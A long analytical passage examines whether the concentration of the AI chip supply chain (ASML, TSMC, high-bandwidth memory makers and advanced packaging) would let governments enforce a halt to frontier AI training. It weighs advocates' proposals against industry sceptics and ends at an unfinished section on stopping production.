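# Chip supply-chain concentration as evidence that halting frontier AI remains possible

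## The argument that chips make a halt possible

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running very large computations on specialised processors called AI chips. A short chain of companies supplies them. ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of the chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, is the best-known designer. For people who fear that humanity could lose control of AI, this concentration is the main reason for saying that a halt is still possible. A halt here means an enforced stop to training AI systems more capable than today's.

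Others think it is too late to halt AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable". Live Science reported a similar split among its readers in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. Of the more than 1,700 who responded to its poll, 46% wanted AI development to stop now, while others thought nobody could stop it any more. The readers chose to take part, so the poll is a poor measure of public opinion.

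Advocates of a halt argue that progress in AI still depends on a few factories, which governments could find and close. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they predict human extinction if anyone builds a machine far more intelligent than people. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar argument in *Building the Pause Button*. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who founded the advocacy organisation Evitable, goes further and wants governments to dismantle the supply chain.

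### What a frontier training run needs

A frontier training run is the months-long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The model is essentially an enormous set of numbers, which a program repeatedly adjusts during training to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a run in total FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

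AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI requires. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that these chips have tens to thousands of times the performance of an ordinary computer processor on AI work, and that Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, costs about $30,000. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count mixed collections in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two.

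A rough calculation shows why developers need so many chips. Suppose a training run takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, somewhat under half its rated speed. A single chip would need 7.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 24,000 years. With 100,000 chips, the run would take around 87 days. A developer with only 1,000 chips would need about 24 years, and its model would be long out of date by the time training finished.

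According to PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. At PauseAI's figure of $10,000 per chip, the chips alone cost $250 million. Yudkowsky and Soares note that by 2025 the largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Hardware on this scale is hard to hide. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs transmission lines and heavy cooling, and its heat is visible from orbit. A state could put the building inside a mountain, but it would still need a power supply. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a US military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, burning roughly a tank truck of fuel a day. Running 200,000 chips would take twenty trucks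 a day.

Software has none of these features. As PauseAI concedes, it "can be copied and distributed very easily", and an official who confiscates one copy cannot know how many others exist. A chip is in one place at a time, and nobody can duplicate it without a factory. In a post on the blog Continuations, a supporter of a negotiated slowdown compares counting chips to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do. He or she expects chips to be easier to account for because they pass through so few chokepoints (steps in a supply chain done by so few firms that stopping those firms stops every later step).

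Anthropic has warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Gordon Goldstein quotes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). This warning conflicts less than it seems to with the argument that chips make a halt possible. A satellite can find a data centre and its power lines, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and would send inspectors into the buildings to take measurements.

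### The four premises and the meanings of "possible"

The advocates differ in their details, but their reasoning has a common form:

1. A frontier training run needs very many specialised chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips, or the machines that make them.
3. Governments have power over those firms.
4. Nothing could replace the lost chips soon.

If all of this is true, a small number of governments could cut off the supply of new AI chips, and no developer could get around them for years. This alone would not halt frontier AI, because existing chips would keep working and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Most advocates therefore add controls on existing chips, and some add controls on research. Cutting off new chips would stop the total stock from growing and give governments time to put these other controls in place.

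Much of the quarrel over whether a halt is "possible" comes from the word itself, which people use in at least three senses.

A halt is physically possible if closing the chip factories would prevent developers from building more capable systems even if they wanted to. This depends on how many chips a training run needs, how few firms can make them, and how long it would take to replace the factories. A closure would achieve little if a developer could train a frontier model on ordinary laptops, or if someone could open a rival chip factory within a year.

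The closure is legally possible if governments have, or could give themselves, the authority to order it. This claim depends mainly on the premise about governments, but the small number of firms also helps because they fall under few jurisdictions. PauseAI notes that the Dutch government already requires permits for exports of ASML's most advanced machines. However, such permits control where a machine goes. An order to stop supplying every customer, including those at home and in allied countries, would be a much larger step, and existing export controls are only partial evidence that a government could take it.

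The argument relies on governments because AI companies have strong reasons not to stop on their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says their chief executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they stopped together. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says a company that held back its next system until it had solved the problem of control would go out of business. PauseAI applies the same reasoning to countries, and expects none to stop alone because that country would lose out economically and strategically while everyone shared the gain in safety.

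None of the four premises bears directly on whether a halt is politically possible, meaning whether leaders would use the powers they have. Concentration may help because fewer governments would have to agree, but it also puts much of the burden on a few countries with a great deal to lose. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has drafted a treaty to restrict AI training, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), "It sure seems like there isn't the political will." Krueger also regards the barriers as political, not technical. Recent events support them, since both Donald Trump and Beijing rejected a proposal far milder than a halt in September 2026, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

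Advocates who call a halt possible mostly mean that it is physically and legally feasible. That can be true even if a halt is politically infeasible, as their opponents often argue.

### How the advocates put it

Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody knows how capable AI can get before it becomes dangerous, so they want to stop AI research and development altogether, for decades if necessary. They attribute current progress to better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms, and look for a way to block each.

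They find chip production the easiest to block, because the concentration of the supply chain makes a halt "easier than one might expect". Governments would order an end to AI chip production and then monitor a small number of key suppliers so that nobody could build a second supply chain in secret. Factories could keep making chips for phones and other consumer goods, while inspectors checked that no AI chips were made on the same lines. A country that tried to rebuild the chain alone would probably need more than a decade.

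Existing chips would take more effort. Governments would have to locate them, then verify that their owners were running only low-capability AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is difficult but manageable as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips.

The plan is weakest on algorithms, where it would rely on laws against certain experiments and publications and on a change of attitude among scientists. Their precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which biologists voluntarily refrained from some experiments with recombinant DNA. They estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people now have the skills to advance the algorithms, but acknowledge that some of the world's tens of millions of software engineers could learn. They present all these measures as first drafts and say they have no expertise in international law.

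PauseAI lists the supply chain's chokepoints in more detail, from raw silicon to finished chip. They include the German firm Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, the mainly Japanese producers of the light-sensitive chemicals used on silicon wafers, and the three companies that dominate the memory used in AI chips. The group gives ASML the most weight. It reports that ASML's most advanced machines have remote kill-switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded, and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built".

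A kill-switch would stop a chipmaking machine from printing more chips but would not affect those already in data centres. A government that wanted to use it for a halt would also need the legal authority, and the agreement of other governments if it wished to avoid a conflict with them. PauseAI's case does not depend on the switch. Its other proposals include a licensing body for companies that use AI chips, a register of where the chips are, and firmware (the basic software inside a device) that would stop a chip from working beyond a set limit without a licence.

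Krueger's proposal is the most drastic of the three. He would have governments remove advanced chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that lets each country check on the others. Governments would compensate companies through buyouts and pay anyone who handed over an unregistered chip, perhaps well above its market price. He accepts that governments might have to monitor former industry workers to prevent a revival, though he thinks this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

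He defends the plan partly by comparing it with what he expects to happen without it. If dangerous AI gradually becomes cheaper to build, governments may end up monitoring everyone. If a disaster takes them by surprise, they may resort to bombing data centres. He thinks a planned removal of the chips would avoid both.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Krueger about how much of the chip industry would survive a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that inspectors can separate AI chips from the rest and leave consumer products almost untouched. Krueger thinks the restrictions may have to be broader, possibly reversing about a decade of progress in AI hardware, but that consumers would lose little besides AI itself. He leaves open how closing the leading factories would affect phones and laptops, although those factories make advanced chips for phones. A broader closure would cost more, and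 the governments that host the industry would be harder to persuade.

### How long the opportunity lasts

None of these advocates thinks the opportunity is permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that governments can still prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but that "it gets harder every month". They give several reasons. More chips leave the factories and end up in more places, so governments have more to track down. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system would need. And if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, developers could copy them freely and run them on much less hardware than it took to train them.

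Krueger expects his plan to become less effective for similar reasons. As knowledge of advanced chipmaking spreads and the number of chips grows, any attempt to collect them will miss more. Models that anyone can download will also improve, making the missed chips more dangerous. PauseAI says only that training runs are hard to hide "at least in the near future".

A halt would also take time to arrange. The essay *Stop AI Now* describes a likely sequence in which the United States decides to stop and approaches China and perhaps a few other powers, these countries agree on how to do it, and the rest of the world joins. Each step could be slow, so the decision would have to come well before the supply chain could no longer be used to enforce a halt. A government that waited for proof of danger might act too late.

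### The view that it is already too late

Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running one, and individuals do not own the chips needed for frontier training, which can number 100,000. This limits the simplest objection to a halt, which is that AI is already too accessible. Greg Benson of the software company SnapLogic told ITPro, in *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, that a pause is "virtually impossible at this point" because the technology moves so fast and individuals can increasingly build and run it themselves. He is largely right about existing AI, since anyone with a good computer can run some models and no government could recall every copy. But his point would defeat the case for a halt only if frontier training also came to need little hardware.

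Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", argues in *The future of AI is already written* that technology follows inevitably from physics and economic incentives, so individual choices change little. The essay cites simultaneous discoveries, such as the process for smelting aluminium that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found in 1886. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects the conclusion in *Technocalvinism* and maintains that societies can choose which technologies to develop first. The aluminium example also fits AI algorithms better than chips, because two inventors can independently have the same idea, but no single inventor could reproduce the knowledge and machinery that a modern chip factory depends on.

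Amodei has made the fullest case from inside the industry that AI development cannot be halted. In January 2026 he wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation. He argued that if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no real means of enforcing a halt.

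Yet in the same essay Amodei asks democracies to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, to hold them back for a few years. He thus agrees with the advocates that whoever controls the chips can slow those who lack them, but he doubts that anyone could turn this control into an agreement binding on all sides. The advocates see the supply chain as the means of enforcement he finds missing. Whether it can serve as one depends a great deal on how many AI chips China can make itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei does not even discuss building the capacity to slow down in case it is needed.

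In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in January that substantial slowing was untenable. He still did not call for a halt. As the Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants more time for safety work while training continues, together with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that reach China.

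The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, also takes a position between the two camps. Its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios's *First look* (2026). Goldstein thinks any pause would require control of the chip supply chain, but he expects the effort to fail because China is unlikely to join.

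In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and concluded that how they build it matters enormously. A growing number of developers makes voluntary restraint harder, but it weakens the argument from chips much less, as long as most developers depend on the same few suppliers.

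## Who makes the chips, and how far production is spreading

Developers still depend on the same few suppliers, but some would be much harder to replace than others. Dozens of companies can assemble AI servers, while ASML has no competitor in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The claim that only a few firms can make AI chips therefore needs checking at each step of production. The factories going up in Arizona, Texas and Japan could also make it less true.

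The most detailed public figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much of the world's supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging goes to the American chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

Companies rarely disclose production numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from what companies do disclose. According to its *Methodology* for the component data, TSMC earned $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025 from 3-nanometre wafers, the silicon discs on which a fab makes many chips at once. At about $20,000 a wafer, that comes to about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of the world's 3-nanometre capacity, world output was about 445,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's output at 385,000, reasonably close to Epoch's estimate. Counts of finished chips are less certain, and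 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a margin of error of roughly 1.5 times in either direction.

### From design to server

By late 2025 most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue came from one model, the B300, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data. Nvidia designs the B300 but owns no chip factories. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, and to check the design for faults before production.

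Three companies sell almost all the software that can handle the design of advanced AI chips: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is largely American but German-owned. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts design software among the supply chain's few key chokepoints. It is probably a weaker chokepoint than chipmaking machines, because designers already have working copies. Withholding updates would matter most when a fab introduced a new process, since the software needs new data for each process.

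Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, which makes the processor on its 4-nanometre process, a trade name that no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. The factory coats a wafer with light-sensitive material, prints a pattern on it, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats these steps layer by layer for about three months. One wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that become chips, and each B300 contains two.

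Analysts often say TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chipmaking processes, and Epoch puts its share at 85% to 95% for processes at 5 nanometres and below. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel come close to competing. Epoch's quarterly estimates for 2025 total about 3.8 million wafers made worldwide with these processes.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time idle if data reached it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) prevents this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as Nvidia's previous-generation H200. Epoch AI puts the price at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the memory in one B300 costs about $2,900 to $5,800. Epoch AI also estimates that memory's share of all spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while the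 processor's share stayed at 13–14%.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM at scale, and SK Hynix is the largest producer. Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in the summer quarter of 2025, or 20% to 25% of the world market by Epoch's estimates. The market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

Manufacturers then package the processor and memory as one unit. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows many more connections than conventional packaging. Virtually all high-end AI chips use CoWoS, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC". Packaging starts about eight weeks before the finished chip ships.

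Many more firms can do the last step, assembling the chips into servers. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them. Nvidia's most popular arrangement puts 72 chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis priced such a rack of B200s, the B300's predecessor, at $3.2 million to $3.5 million.

The table gives figures for the whole chain outside China. Nobody publishes replacement times for most links, so those in the last column are rough estimates based on how long firms have taken to build similar capacity.

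| Link | Capable firms | Latest share | Output | Time to replace the leading firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google (with Broadcom), AMD, Amazon and some smaller designers | Nvidia: about 66% of computing power shipped in late 2025 | About 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 | Rivals already sell alternatives; a new design takes a few years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Nearly all between them | Licences, so no useful count | Several years |
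| EUV machines | ASML | Close to 100% | Roughly 40–50 machines a year | Probably more than ten years |
| Advanced wafers (5 nm and below) | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TSMC: about 90% | About 3.8 million wafers in 2025 | Two to three years to build a fab, plus years to move designs |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix largest; Micron about 20–25% in mid-2025 | About $35 billion in 2025 | Two to three years for existing makers to add lines |
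| Advanced packaging | TSMC; Intel and specialist packagers have related methods | TSMC: nearly all high-end AI chips | About 600,000 wafers in 2025 | A few years |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro and many others | No firm is essential | Not a limit on supply | Months |

The main bottleneck has changed from year to year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the bottleneck. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Advanced wafers may be the next bottleneck, as Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to the 3-nanometre process.

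These shortages are in the inputs that most distinguish AI chips from other electronics. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Phones, laptops and networking equipment took most of the other wafers. In the later explorer, the designers' share of CoWoS is 80–85%, after TSMC expanded. A government that wanted to stop AI chip production without disrupting phones would therefore do better to act on packaging and HBM than on wafer fabs. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who think inspectors could separate AI chips from consumer products, over Krueger, who expects a broader closure.

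But the low share of wafers also makes a halt harder to enforce. The same fab can make processors for phones or for AI, and AI companies have been able to get more wafers by outbidding other customers. Inspectors would have to watch every advanced fab, including those that have never made an AI chip.

### How an EUV machine works

Lithography is printing with light. A machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of it onto the coated wafer. A simple formula gives the finest line the machine can print:

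smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k covers everything else in the process, and engineers can reduce it to about 0.3 (the physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25). The best DUV immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a smaller aperture of 0.33, an EUV machine can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. ASML's newest model has an aperture of 0.55 and can print lines about 7 nanometres wide.

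A fab can get past the limit of a DUV machine by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Chinese fabs make advanced chips this way. Each extra pass takes time and can be misaligned, which raises costs and lowers yield (the share of working chips on a wafer).

EUV light is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a generator fires about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second across a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses.

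The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even the best lose about 30% of the light. After eleven reflections, only 0.7¹¹, or about 2%, is left. The light source must therefore be extremely powerful, and the mirrors smooth almost to the width of an atom. The machine must also keep the wafer and mask aligned to within a few nanometres while processing well over 100 wafers an hour.

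ASML buys most of this from suppliers. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and the German firm Trumpf makes the high-powered laser. ASML's own division in San Diego, which grew out of the American company Cymer, develops and builds the light source. Casteels (2026) reports in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that ASML has thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries. One machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to Huxiu's *为什么欧洲做得出光刻机，却做不出大模型？* (2026), a Chinese article on why Europe can build lithography machines but not leading AI models.

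### Why ASML has no rival

A company that wanted to compete with ASML would need suppliers equivalent to Zeiss and Trumpf, or would have to persuade those two firms to supply it. It would also need customers, but only a handful of chipmakers buy EUV machines, and each would be risking a fab worth tens of billions of dollars on an untested product.

Nikon and Canon of Japan once led the lithography market. Both worked on EUV and gave up. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until 2018 and 2019. In 2012, when EUV was still in technical and financial trouble, ASML needed help from its customers, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung all invested in the company, as Huxiu recounts. A new entrant could hardly expect the same help, because these chipmakers now have a supplier whose machines work.

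A successful rival to ASML would earn a great deal. ASML's revenue in 2025 was more than €32 billion. Huxiu cites a JPMorgan estimate, reported by Reuters, that ASML had 94% of the whole lithography market that year and close to 100% of EUV, with its capacity sold out into 2027. ASML is an especially good example of Belfield's argument about the chip supply chain, which is that if near-monopolies keep earning high margins despite attempts to compete, the barriers to entry must be very high.

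Some companies are trying to avoid EUV. Since 2023, Canon has offered a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer, and the American start-up Substrate announced in 2025 that it could print them with X-rays. Either approach might eventually let chipmakers do without ASML, but leading fabs still order EUV machines. China is making the most serious effort to build a full replacement.

### The new fabs

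TSMC's fabs are concentrated in Taiwan, which China claims and could attack. Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe have been paying chipmakers to build fabs elsewhere, and several large projects are under way.

TSMC itself has done the most to spread production. It began volume production at its first fab in Arizona in late 2024 and plans to open a second, for 3-nanometre chips, in 2027. In 2022 it said the two would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, equal to about 16% of the world's advanced output in 2025. It has since expanded the plan to six fabs. The Arizona fabs are not yet a separate supply chain, however. *TSMC Risk*, an early 2026 Stratechery essay, points out that their chips still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC also plans to build packaging plants in Arizona. Once they open, the United States could make complete processors without Taiwan,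 although it would still need HBM.

Samsung has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas, with production planned for 2026. In 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. Unusually, Samsung makes both processors and HBM and also packages them, so it could in principle produce a whole AI chip alone. But it has struggled to match TSMC's yield and win customers.

Intel started volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025. Stratechery judges that Intel has not fully caught up with TSMC but is "in the ballpark", and that no start-up could hope to get that close for decades.

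Japan is trying to produce advanced chips through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with large government subsidies and technology from IBM. Rapidus opened a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It has never run a commercial fab, so reaching mass production even a year or two late would be remarkable.

Musk announced the most ambitious project, Terafab, in early 2026. He argued that the world could not produce enough chips for Tesla or data centres in space. Intel joined within a month, and Tesla is to use Intel's next process, 14A (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

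It is unclear how big Terafab would be. Zafar's report gives no start date or planned capacity, but compares the demand Terafab would create to that of plants making millions of wafers a month. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called Terafab an example of a major project and said that some memory plants in Korea were also "million-of-wafer" fabs, but didn't say over what period. If Musk meant a million wafers a month, he was proposing almost three times the world's output of advanced wafers in late 2025, which was about 360,000 a month.

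None of this will much change the supply of AI chips before 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025. Wei expected this investment to add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, but he hoped it would narrow the gap between supply and demand in 2028 and 2029.

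Customers have also been slow to leave TSMC. Getting a chip working on another company's process takes years, and a failed product could cost far more than a cheaper wafer would save. But Stratechery argues that the shortage will eventually change this calculation. Cloud companies are losing revenue because they cannot get enough chips, and TSMC has little reason to take bigger risks for them unless it fears losing them to a competitor. On this view, the cloud companies should pay whatever it takes to make Samsung or Intel a real alternative.

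If that happens, TSMC will become less of a chokepoint, but ASML will remain one because all the new fabs buy their EUV machines from it, as do the memory makers. More fabs outside Taiwan would make ASML more important to enforcing a halt, since a government could no longer stop most advanced production by closing one company's plants. ASML also seems to know where its machines are. Casteels reports the company's claim that it can account for every installed EUV system through remote telemetry.

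The new fabs mainly change which governments have to agree to a halt. Closing Taiwan's fabs is enough if nearly all advanced wafers come from there. But if Arizona, Texas and Hokkaido make a large share, the American and Japanese governments also have to close factories they paid for and lose the jobs and votes that depend on them.

### Nvidia's rivals

Chip designers already face much more competition than chip manufacturers do. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2.96 million H100s, or 65.5% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored infographic. Google came next with 976,000 (about 22%), then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei with 132,000.

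Nvidia's customers have good reason to look for alternatives. Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A company that designs its own chip can keep some of the difference. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Google claims that its seventh-generation TPU costs about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's competing server. Google now also sells outsiders access to its TPUs, and Anthropic has committed to using up to one million of them.

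Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the late-2025 total of 4.5 million H100-equivalents had grown at that rate, it would have reached about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share would still have been about 22%. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that TPU shipments may have grown more because the whole market expanded than because Google took business from Nvidia.

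More companies are starting to design their own AI chips. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first self-designed chip and Google's new TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the TPU was comparable to or better than Nvidia's latest chip, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter, more than three times that of a year earlier, and Tan thought the business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Meta and Microsoft also design chips, but Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

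A government that acted only against Nvidia would therefore miss about a third of new computing power. But nearly all of Nvidia's American rivals depend on the same manufacturers. TSMC makes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's main AI chips, and it packages them with memory from the same three suppliers. New companies also usually enter the market by ordering from TSMC, often through Broadcom. A halt that covered TSMC's packaging lines would affect almost all of these companies at once.

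Designers could also make the supply chain more diverse by having Samsung or Intel make their chips. Tesla's contracts are the clearest sign of this, but Tesla's chips are mainly for cars and robots. TSMC's position among the four largest American designers of AI chips for data centres had barely weakened by the end of 2025.

### The comparison with nuclear suppliers

Belfield argues that this chain is narrower than the one behind nuclear weapons. Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps a list of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and nuclear uses. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to a 2019 study by Doyle that Belfield cites. For AI chips, he writes in his introduction that many steps have one to three companies. He later writes that many steps have only one, citing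 a 2024 survey by Girish Sastry and colleagues.

Epoch's more recent data fit the first version better. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and TSMC is nearly the only packager of high-end AI chips. Advanced wafers, HBM and design software each have three suppliers, although TSMC is far ahead of the other two in wafers. Even so, the chip supply chain is clearly more concentrated than the market for any item in the nuclear count.

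The two counts measure slightly different things. An item on the nuclear list may be a particular kind of furnace, pump or machine tool, whereas a step in the chip chain is a whole industrial process with its own suppliers. A list of every part and chemical in a fab would include many with a dozen makers or more. This matters less for a halt than it might seem, because one irreplaceable item is enough to stop production. A would-be bomb-maker faces fewer such items, and can turn to another manufacturer if the first refuses to sell.

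Nuclear programmes also need much less output. A few dozen kilograms of enriched uranium are enough for a bomb, so a country can make what it needs in a small, inefficient plant run for years. Pakistan and North Korea both built weapons despite export controls. A frontier training run needs 100,000 or more of the best chips at once, and a small secret fab could not produce that many soon enough to be useful.

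Belfield adds that AI chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. That is true while competition continues, but in a halt nobody would be getting newer chips, so a country with a large store of old ones would be at much less of a disadvantage.

Belfield wants to use the concentration of the supply chain to steer AI development rather than halt it. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries would export advanced AI chips only to states whose AI regulation had passed an international inspection. Governments would have an incentive to join so that they could keep buying chips. He also suggests a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves. Organisers of a halt could not offer new frontier chips as a reward, so they would have to rely more on fear of the technology or on penalties. His comparison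 is good evidence that suppliers can be controlled, but weaker evidence that countries would accept a complete stop.

### Would copying the chain take more than a decade?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a country rebuilding the supply chain alone would probably need more than ten years. Belfield gives a looser estimate, describing self-sufficiency in AI chips as "years if not decades away". The industry's record suggests that the time needed depends heavily on which part of the supply chain is being rebuilt.

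Packaging capacity can expand much faster than that. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and Epoch uses industry reports that put it at 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. A newcomer would need longer because TSMC already knew how to do it, but Intel and several specialist packagers have much of the necessary experience.

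A fab takes two to three years to build, and a company also has to learn to run it. Rapidus is the best test of how fast a newcomer can reach mass production. If it keeps to its schedule, it will get there about five years after it was founded. But it has had machines from ASML, a process from IBM and the support of a rich government. A country under an enforced halt would not get machines or a process from abroad.

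Lithography is the strongest support for the ten-year claim. ASML took about twelve years to get from its prototypes to volume production, after a long period of research by laboratories in several countries, and it could buy from the best suppliers in the world. A determined state might be quicker today, because ASML has shown that the method works, its engineers can change jobs, and published patents describe many of the parts. But that state would also have to reproduce the mirrors, the laser and the other components largely on its own. More than ten years is a reasonable estimate for a country starting from nothing, though nobody can be confident of it with only one successful case to go on.

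However, China would not be starting at the moment of a halt, because it has been working on its own equipment for years. A country also would not have to copy the whole chain to make useful AI chips, since DUV machines can produce them at a higher cost. The ten-year estimate is for matching today's leading technology, and a government willing to pay more for worse chips could have them sooner.

Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland already have fabs that use EUV machines, so they would not need to copy the machines. If one of these countries left an agreement, it could try to restart its fabs, and the main obstacle would be keeping the machines running without ASML's spare parts and engineers. The new fabs increase this risk because they put more working machines in more places, even though ASML makes them all.

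## What would happen if chip production stopped

The effect of shutting down one stage of the supply chain depends mainly on how far that stage is from the finished chip. A fab that cannot buy another lithography machine will keep processing wafers with the ones it has. But if TSMC closed its packaging lines, new AI chips would run out within weeks. In either case, the chips already in data centres would keep working.

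### If ASML stopped supplying machines

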